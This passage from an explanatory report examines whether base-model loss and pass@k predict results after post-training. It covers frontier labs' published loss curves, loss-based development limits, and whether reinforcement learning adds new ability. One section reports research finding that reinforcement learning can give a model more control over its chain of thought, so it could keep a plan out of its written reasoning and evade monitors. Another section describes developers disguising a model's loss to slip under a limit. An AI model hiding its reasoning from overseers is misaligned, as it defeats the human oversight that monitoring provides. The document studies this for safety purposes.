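| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@1 after SFT predicted scores after RL fairly well but missed some important cases. Training on the same examples eight times rather than twice gave higher scores after SFT but lower scores after RL. Training on the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores quickly but left less room for improvement during RL. In both cases, SFT probably narrowed the range of answers the model gave.

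Held-out loss rose as the model began to memorise its examples, which revealed the excessive repetition. For the Mistral model, it raised the share of variation explained in the final scores from 0.29 to 0.79, compared with 0.57 for pass@64. The researchers omitted held-out loss from the last two rows because solutions from one dataset can be easier for models trained on that dataset.

These correlations come from only two models. For a third, Qwen3 4B, final scores stayed almost the same or fell with more SFT, so the researchers treated it as an example and did not test the predictors on it. They also report the best result from at least four RL runs for each SFT version, which may make prediction look easier than it would be for a developer who can do only one run.

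*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu) reports an even clearer reversal in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write code. With more SFT, the best pass@10 during RL fell from 81% to 48%, and versions with higher pass@1 before RL tended to finish lower. The paper also shows that the average learning signal in a group of answers is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success, so it vanishes when the model always fails or always succeeds.

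Two methods are meant to prevent this during SFT. *TailSFT* (2026) leaves out examples that the model already fits well, to preserve coverage. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to solution steps that the model is likely to take on its own. The second method led to better models after RL on both logic puzzles and mathematics.

Pass@k has also helped predict results after RL outside language. In *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), researchers trained robots to imitate recorded movements and then improved them with RL. Among checkpoints with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k at large k performed better after RL. On some tasks, a much earlier checkpoint with lower pass@1 but higher pass@k overtook the others with enough RL.

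### Base models for coding agents

Sampling whole solutions helps little when every base model fails. This is common in agentic coding tasks, where the model must read files, edit them and run tests over many steps. Before post-training, a model usually cannot issue the commands correctly, so its pass@k stays near zero however well it knows code.

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting near the end of the task. It replays a successful attempt by a strong finished model and runs the tests after each change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. The paper then gives a base model everything before that step and either measures its loss on the successful edit or lets it write its own edits and tests them.

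The team compared ten public base models with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the finished models that developers had built from them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems.

| Measure on the base model | Rank correlation with final score |
|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | −0.39 |
| RepoBench (completing code in a larger project) | 0.83 |
| Loss on every step of the successful attempt | 0.92 |
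| Loss on the decisive edit only | 0.96 |
| Pass@16 from the decisive step | 0.99 |

For the two losses, a positive value means that lower loss went with a higher final score. Loss therefore ranked these models well, even though their developers used different post-training. The choice of text probably mattered, as did the spread in strength, since the ten models range from small ones such as Nemotron 3 Nano to very large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

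The last three rows differ little in practice. With ten models, a correlation of 0.99 means that one pair of adjacent models is ranked in the wrong order. Restricting the loss to the decisive edit corrected two wrongly ordered pairs. The study shows clearly that HumanEval is a poor predictor, but ten models are too few to establish which of the top three measures is best.

### Component skills

A model may be unable to produce a full solution but still have every skill the solution requires. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that developers should measure both the model's skills and its ability to produce full solutions. If full solutions already appear among the model's samples, RL can make them more frequent. If the model has the skills but never combines them, it may first need examples that combine them. If it lacks a skill, it probably needs more training on that skill before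 RL.

Qu tested this with puzzles on five-digit strings. One operation rotates the string and the other adds three to its first digit, and each puzzle requires two to four operations in sequence. Three small language models learned different parts of the task and then received identical RL training. Each entry in the table shows pass@64 before RL, followed by pass@1 after it.

| Training before RL | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
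|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, 300 combined examples | 3% → 17% | 2% → 23% | 9% → 40% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, 100 combined examples | 18% → 45% | 63% → 98% | 7% → 31% |
| Both, 300 combined examples | 89% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 53% → 87% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations but gained nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution. Qu found that Gemma, which seems to be an exception, had solved 6 of 2,000 training puzzles at least once in 64 tries, so RL had a few rare successes to reinforce. Pass@64 on a few test puzzles can therefore miss abilities that matter during training.

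The tests of separate skills were less reliable. Models that had learned the addition only from combined examples almost always failed when tested on it alone, yet used it correctly in some full solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that measuring separate skills improves on pass@k. For ordinary mathematics or coding problems, researchers would also have to decide what the component skills are.

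### Random changes to the parameters

Another approach is to test parameter settings near a model's current ones. *Neural Thickets* (2026) defines solution density as the probability that a random change to the parameters improves the model's score by at least a chosen margin. A high density would mean that post-training has many ways to improve the model. Density rose with size among instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

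Springer and colleagues showed with their small pretrained models that adding noise can reveal fragility that loss doesn't show. But the Qwen comparison is weak evidence that solution density predicts better than loss, because larger models in one family usually also have lower loss. A harder test would compare the solution density of models with the same size and loss, then give them identical post-training.

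### Predicting improvement on individual problems

Predicting a final score is easier than predicting what post-training will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 post-training runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. For competition problems that the starting model solved less than about 10% of the time, Duan compared the gains with measures available before post-training, including the model's success rate and the probability it gave to a correct solution.

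Separate runs from the same starting model largely agreed on which problems improved, so the gains were not mostly due to chance. But the best measures available beforehand explained only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one model and 24% for the other. For final accuracy, the figures were 54% and 58%. Final accuracy is easier to predict because it partly reflects how good the model already was.

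The gains of another finished model trained from the same base model predicted a new run's gains better than all the earlier measures combined. The correlation was 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the combined measures. Gains on the two base models correlated at only 0.25, so results from one base model may transfer poorly to another.

### What each measure costs

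| Measure | Work required | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Process held-out text once | Chess models, and language models mostly up to 8 billion parameters |
| Loss on held-out solutions | Process the solutions once after SFT | Two models, mathematics |
| Pass@64 after SFT | Generate at least 64 answers per problem | Two models, mathematics |
| Loss on the decisive edit | Collect and replay successful attempts by stronger models, then process them once | Ten base models, coding agents |
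| Pass@16 from the decisive step | The same preparation, then generate and test 16 edits per attempt | Ten base models, coding agents |
| Component skills | Divide each task into skills and write a test for each | Three small models, digit puzzles |
| Random parameter changes | Run a benchmark on many altered copies | One model family, without a test of later RL |
| Gains of an earlier finished model | Complete or obtain a post-training run, then sample a few dozen answers per problem | Two models with 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics |

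Pass@k takes a lot of compute, especially when answers are long, and Kang and colleagues averaged over 256 answers per problem to get stable estimates. They suggest first discarding versions that have both a high held-out loss and a low score, then sampling answers from the rest.

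## What do loss measurements of leading models show?

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's finished models improved greatly while the loss of most of its base models hardly changed. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly. Until late that year, outsiders could not see either pattern, because leading companies almost never published their losses. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

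### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The software company Weights & Biases explains in an account of the work on GPT-4.5 that questions from public benchmarks, or close variants of them, often turn up in training data, so a rising score may reflect memorization. Using private code largely avoids this problem.

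GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce major new results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. The first forecast can't be checked in advance from these loss measurements. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Post-training also contributed to what OpenAI's finished models can do, so the mathematical results can't be attributed to a loss of 0.76 alone.

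METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis two days after OpenAI's post. In it, Cotra and Denain fitted one straight line to the losses up to February 2026 and another to those after it. The first falls by about 0.022 a year and the second by about 0.156, seven times as fast. In the nine months to November 2026, the second line drops by about 0.12, more than the first does in over three years. At that rate, OpenAI would need about five months to get from 0.76 to 0.69. But the second line covers less than a year, and the whole series has only 13 models, one of which METR left out of the fit because it was still internal. A few unusually good or bad models could change the slope a lot.

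The average of 0.022 a year is also misleading for the earlier period, because nearly all the progress came at the start. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the first line falls from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, despite being almost three years newer, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had a lower loss than the models released around it, and OpenAI did not return to that level until GPT-5.5.

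Benchmark scores kept rising during this flat stretch. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which o1-mini, released in September 2024, scores 136.6 and o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.1. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Since the first reasoning model appeared, the best ECI score from any company has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

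Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. These probably account for the largest share of the progress, but his conclusion assumes that loss on code captures everything that matters about a base model. The experiments on training data described earlier give reason to doubt this. Better data could have made the base models easier to improve with RL without changing their loss on this one sample.

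The published series also does not show why the loss started to fall faster. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI used more compute, and if they lie below it, the company found better methods or data. A statement from Anthropic hints that methods matter a great deal. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less.

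### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

Each company measures loss on its own text, so Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights. Even the steepness of a curve depends partly on the text. In the figures from Magic given earlier, DeepSeek's model had more than three times as much loss on worked mathematics solutions as on private code. An improvement that cut both losses by a tenth would therefore make the curve for the solutions fall more than three times as steeply. The date at which a curve bends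 depends less on the choice of text.

Kaplan also compared finished models whose base models had similar losses. The table gives the figures as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The losses of OpenAI's models were measured on OpenAI's code, and the scores are from Anthropic's own capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
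| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

Anthropic's index differs slightly from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. Anthropic's 149 for o3 is just above Epoch AI's 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, but the difference is small compared with the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

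Those 22 points confirm that, for leading models, loss alone does not determine the finished model's score. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have such similar losses that OpenAI may well have built them on the same base model or closely related ones.

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, as expected. But o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. The comparison with GPT-4o is fairer, because neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o writes out long reasoning before it answers.

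A rough calculation shows how much post-training and reasoning contributed. If the difference of 0.028 in loss accounted for the whole 10-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a gain of 22 points would take a reduction of about 0.062. At the average rate before 2026, OpenAI would have needed almost three years of pretraining progress for that, but it released o3 only 11 months after GPT-4o. The required reduction may be even larger, because GPT-4.5 probably also had better post-training than GPT-4o, in which case the lower loss accounted for fewer than 10 points.

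o3 and GPT-4.5 had different post-training, so these results don't show that o3 would have been just as good with a worse base model, or that GPT-4.5's lower loss was wasted. In the chess experiments, where every model had the same post-training, lower loss almost always led to a higher score after RL. A version of GPT-4.5 post-trained like o3 might well have beaten o3. The four OpenAI models in the table also span only 0.028 nats, about an eighth of the range of the full series from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. When losses are this close, other differences between models easily outweigh the differences in loss.

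### Thinking time

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 comes partly from training and partly from the far greater computation o3 does for each answer. Loss can't reflect this extra computation, because the base model predicts each token without writing out any reasoning first. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote in a post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

Extra thinking can still raise a score a great deal. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding the right approach to a problem on each try, and can recognise the right approach once it finds it. It solves 20% of such problems with one try and 83% with eight independent tries in its chain of thought, with the same pretraining loss. RL teaches a model to use thinking time well, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Running o3 with its reasoning cut short would partly separate them, but a model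 trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when it can't.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first of the three Claude models that could think at length before answering, which may account for part of its 7-point lead over Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The 3-point gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 is smaller, but it is a cleaner example of improvement at equal loss because neither model could do this.

### Ivanov's regression

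A few pairs of models are enough to show that loss alone doesn't determine benchmark scores, but not to estimate how fast models typically improve at a fixed loss, especially since Kaplan chose the pairs to make a point. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this rate from all open-weight reasoning models that had both an ECI score and a published base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine. The remaining 19 models have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026.

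Ivanov measured the losses of the base models directly, corrected them for differences in tokenizer, and fitted a linear formula:

$$S = a - bL + ct + \varepsilon$$

$S$ is the finished model's ECI score, $L$ is the base model's loss, $t$ is the finished model's release date in years, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the formula misses. The coefficient $c$ is how much higher a model is expected to score than one with the same base loss released a year earlier. The fit gave $c$ = 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

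The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Models with a fixed base loss improved by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of that rate (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Over the 18 months that the data covers, the best models gained about 20 points and models with a fixed base loss gained about 10.

The models vary widely in size, so a small model from 2026 can have the same loss as a much larger one from 2025. This solves much of the problem of separating the effect of loss from that of date. If the models had all been about the same size, newer ones would nearly always have had lower losses, and the regression could hardly have distinguished the two effects. But because of the range in size, many comparisons at equal loss are between a small new model and a large old one. Developers often train small models on the answers of stronger ones, and any benefit from that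 would count as progress at fixed loss.

More generally, $c$ includes every change over time that affects scores but not loss, such as better RL, longer thinking, mid-training data that suits reasoning, and tuning to the benchmarks in the index. The regression can't separate these, so the 52% is not an estimate of the share of progress due to post-training.

The loss coefficient has the opposite problem, because it can include some of the effect of post-training. Suppose that the true score depends on loss and on the quality of post-training, $P$:

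$$S = a - bL + \gamma P$$

Suppose also that post-training improves over time but is better for models with low loss, because a company that can afford a strong base model can also afford more RL:

$$P = p_0 + \delta t - \eta L$$

Putting the second formula into the first gives

$$S = (a+\gamma p_0) - (b+\gamma\eta)L + \gamma\delta\, t$$

A regression on loss and date would estimate the effect of loss as $b+\gamma\eta$, although the true effect is only $b$. If $b$ is 100 points per nat and $\gamma\eta$ is 50, the regression would predict that lowering the loss by 0.1 nats adds 15 points, but a developer who did so without improving post-training would gain only 10. A high R² would not reveal this error, because the regression fits equally well however much of the estimated effect is due to post-training.

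The two numbers in the ratio also come from different sets of models. The 6.9 points come from all 19 models, including small ones that never held a record, while the 13.3 points come from the trend of the record holders. Models from the same developer often share data and methods, so these 19 provide less independent evidence than 19 unrelated models would. When Ivanov used only one developer's models, the result sometimes changed considerably, although the confidence intervals still included 52%.

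The figure may be too low for the leading companies in 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 10 points higher, a rate of roughly 15 points a year at nearly equal loss. On Epoch AI's scale, o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1, released four months earlier, a rate of about 13 points a year. Both rates are at least 1.4 times the upper end of Ivanov's interval. Short intervals between hand-picked models exaggerate such rates, but the difference is probably also due to Ivanov's sample. All of his models could already reason at length, so the regression leaves out the largest single jump, from models such as GPT-4o to the first reasoning models.

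Ivanov wanted to know how much a limit on base loss would slow AI development. If the result also held for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, progress would continue at about half its current speed. The actual rate would probably be higher, because companies that could no longer lower their loss would move staff and compute to post-training.

### Ability without written reasoning

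Loss seems to be a better guide to one part of a finished model's ability, solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* because developers rely on reading a model's chain of thought to notice when it plans something harmful, and a model that can do difficult work without writing anything down is harder to monitor. They found that lower base-model perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes to the architecture.

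RL had a different effect in the same study. Combined with training on text generated by other models, it could increase a model's control over the content of its chain of thought. That also makes monitoring less reliable, since the model could keep a plan out of its written reasoning. The researchers describe both measures as imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a blog post that collects evidence on the subject, reports a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. OpenAI has published the relationship between its models' losses and their time horizons without written reasoning. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. draganover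 calls on the other leading companies to publish the same comparison.

One reason to expect this relationship is that a model has to do all the necessary work inside the network, in one pass, both when it predicts the next token of a held-out text and when it answers a question immediately. Suppose a line of held-out code ends with the result of a short calculation. A base model that can do the calculation internally gives the right digits a high probability, and after post-training it can probably also answer a question about that calculation without writing any steps.

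This helps explain Kaplan's table. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, so they should be much closer in ability when neither writes out its reasoning. Loss doesn't determine this ability exactly, because architecture also affects it. The post by draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs through the same layers several times before producing each token. Such a model can do more unwritten work per token, so its ability without a chain of thought may rise by more than its loss would predict.

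### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of its curve could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. How much a small sample matters depends on which differences one wants to explain. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.8 nats, a plausible but invented figure, the standard error of the average over $n$ independent tokens is

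$$\frac{1.8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 0.018 for 10,000 tokens, 0.006 for 100,000 and 0.002 for a million. The real error is larger because neighbouring tokens in a program are not independent, but some of it cancels when two models predict the same text, because the same tokens tend to be hard for both. The difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3 is almost certainly meaningless. The difference of 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 could be uncertain if the sample is very small. Chance can hardly explain a fall of more than 0.1 in 2026.

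Ord also criticised the choice of code as the test text, and a larger sample of the same kind would not answer that criticism. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. If so, part of the acceleration in 2026 would reflect the greater emphasis on code in training. Ivanov tested a related possibility by measuring the open-weight models on three mixtures of text, all newer than the models' training data: web pages, code, and miscellaneous material. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the main result changed little from one mixture to another.

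That is good evidence that loss on code is an acceptable way to rank open-weight models, but weaker evidence about the bend in OpenAI's curve. Two losses can correlate strongly across 19 models that differ greatly in size even if one has recently fallen faster than the other at a single company. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same series for a fixed sample of ordinary prose.

A change of tokenizer may distort the earlier comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and GPT-4o used a newer one called o200k. If OpenAI's figures are uncorrected averages per token, and the newer tokens are 5% longer on this code (a number chosen for illustration), GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 per old token, and its improvement on GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. Pretraining would then have contributed more between 2023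 and 2024 than the chart suggests, and Mowshowitz's conclusion about post-training would need some revision. The comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would still hold unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

Companies have had little reason to manipulate their losses so far, but that would change if a rule depended on them. Under an upper limit on progress, a company would want its model to look worse than it is. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but could still be very capable.

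Subtler methods would also work, such as making the model overconfident. A model that chooses between two possible tokens, gives its first choice a probability of 0.6, and is right 60% of the time has an average loss of 0.67. If the developer makes it give the same first choice a probability of 0.95, the loss rises to 1.23, although its first choices stay the same. The developer could reverse the change before deploying the model. An inspector with access to the model could correct for this particular trick by rescaling the probabilities, but would first have to suspect it.

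### A limit based on loss

Pachocki proposes that companies adopt what Kaplan's reply calls "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers this much better than a limit on compute, because a company that finds more efficient methods can build a stronger model with the same compute. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures, but 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out his three objections to basing a limit on loss. First, loss misses progress from RL, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, companies could make their losses look worse by adjusting how they train, with almost no harm to the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push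 companies towards RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments (sets of tasks with automatic rewards) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from Anthropic's reply that companies could spend the wait finding better ways to train, and so move quickly once the limit rises. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

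## How much has post-training raised benchmark scores, and is the gain new ability?

Post-training has raised scores on competition mathematics by 60 points or more on a single base model, but has changed scores on knowledge tests far less. Researchers broadly agree on these figures but disagree about whether the gains are new ability. Some think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally, while others think it can teach the model something new.

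### DeepSeek's models

An early and much-discussed case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base with RL and no SFT. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems and earned a reward for a correct final answer in the required format. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) quotes an earlier figure of 71.0%. Some of the gain came from longer answers. The score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

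DeepSeek then built its main model, R1, from the same base in four stages. The table gives the score in per cent after each stage.

| Benchmark | First SFT | First RL | Second SFT | Second RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
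| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred responses) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

The largest gains were on the kinds of task each stage trained on. The first RL stage concentrated on reasoning problems and added 15 points on AIME. The second SFT stage added general text and software engineering data, and the code-editing score rose by 19 points. The last stage added reward models trained on preferences, and the AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points. The SWE-bench Verified score rose by less than 10 points over the three later stages. DeepSeek had run little RL on software engineering because checking each answer took too long.

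After the first SFT stage, which used only thousands of examples, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 15.6% for the base model at the start of R1-Zero's training. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. The base model probably had most of the knowledge already and needed to learn to work through a problem at length.

### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives scores after each stage of post-training for a 32-billion-parameter version. The team used about 2.25 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), and about 100,000 prompts for RL. They released one model after 750 steps of RL and another after 2,300.

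| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
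| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |

RL nearly doubled the score on IFBench, added 7 to 8 points on AIME 2025 and OMEGA, and added about 1 point on MMLU. Instruction following, which IFBench tests, suits RL well because a program can check requirements such as whether a response has exactly three paragraphs. The changes on GPQA are too small to interpret, because repeated runs of the same model typically differ by about 1.5 points on that benchmark. Scores had not fully levelled off at 2,300 steps, when the team ran out of compute.

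Most of the gain in mathematics was already present after SFT. The team tested the base model on different benchmarks, so the exact gain from SFT is unknown, but the previous generation allows a rough comparison. OLMo 2 Instruct, also with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.9% on AIME 2025 and 77.1% on MMLU. Olmo 3 scored 66.2% and 85.3% after SFT. Post-training explains only part of this difference, because Olmo 3 also had a better base model and its mid-training had already included instructions and written reasoning.

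SFT itself doesn't either, because its reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models, and R1's skill came partly from RL. SFT on these examples passes on some of what another model learned. DeepSeek found this method very effective for small models, and it takes less compute than RL. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1*, small models did better after SFT on R1's reasoning than after the same RL applied to them directly.

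This kind of imitation had limits for Olmo 3. More SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. When the team instead paired answers from Qwen3 32B with much poorer ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and trained on the pairs with DPO, most scores went up.

Scores on agent tasks also depend on tools. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model answered 3.3% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA from memory and 79.2% with search and browsing. Qwen 2.5 7B gained almost as much from the same tools. On LitQA2, however, tools raised Olmo's score by 13.8 points and lowered Qwen's by 6.2. Most of the gain on SimpleQA therefore comes from access to a search engine, while training in tool use may matter more on harder questions.

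### The trend since the first reasoning models

Epoch AI calculated the rates given earlier for the Epoch Capabilities Index by fitting a straight line to the record-setting models in each group. The rates were 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line started almost 5 points above the other in September 2024 and was about 8 points above it by February 2025.

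If the non-reasoning trend had continued at the same rate, it would have reached about 144 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. RL doesn't explain the whole 18-point difference, because base models also improved quickly in 2026. The two rates also describe mostly different periods, since the slower, non-reasoning trend ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model.

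The timing is uncertain as well. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had almost doubled in speed, but dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 make a cleaner comparison because both were built on DeepSeek-V3-Base and released less than a month apart. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scores 139.7, so better post-training and longer thinking added 6.6 points, about as much as a year of progress in non-reasoning models. The gap between GPT-4o and o3, whose base models had nearly equal losses, is larger, but OpenAI had almost a year between them to improve its methods.

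### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the sceptical view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Shen and colleagues' summary, Yue and Chen's team found that base models match or beat their RL-trained versions on pass@k when k is large. The team concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning patterns the base model already prefers.

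Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the RL-trained model at 18 attempts per problem. RL has made 60 problems easy, but the trained model can no longer solve 40 that the base model sometimes could. The RL-trained model is still much better for someone who wants a single answer. To match its 54% on a single attempt, the base model would need 16 attempts at each problem and a reliable way to pick out the correct answer.

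DeepSeek's explanation of R1-Zero is close to the sceptical view. Guo and colleagues write that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, code and reasoning, so the base model could already generate plausible solutions for RL to pick out and reinforce. They also describe an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to write "wait" and reconsider its work far more often. But according to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that base models already do this before RL.

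Even if RL adds no new solutions, it must do more than make the model memorise which answers were correct. Based on the published settings, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers to roughly 208,000 different problems, or about 26 per problem. It then scored far higher on competition problems outside that set. The model must have learned something general about which approaches work, which a base model that finds the right approach only once in 20 attempts has not learned.

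### Lucky guesses

Pass@k at large k can also make a base model look better than it is, because most benchmarks check only the final answer. Sixteen random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 99% of the time. If a model has a 2% chance of guessing the right number on a mathematics problem, its pass@256 is 99%. This objection is weaker for code that must pass many tests and for chess puzzles whose solutions are several moves long.

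Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied a task where guessing would hide the whole effect of RL. A model receives a row of bits, each +1 or −1, and must give their product, known as the parity. Some training examples give only the result, while others multiply the bits one at a time and write down every intermediate product. These longer examples are easy to learn from because each step involves only one new bit. Learning to give the parity of many bits in a single step would take an impractical number of examples.

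In one experiment with 50 bits, a quarter of the examples were long. After training on about 10 million examples, the model did no better than chance when it always chose the most probable next token. RL then quickly raised accuracy to 100%, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50.

The model had in fact learned the long method during pretraining, but used it in only a quarter of its sampled answers. In the rest it guessed. If $p$ is the share of long examples, the accuracy of sampled answers is

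$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

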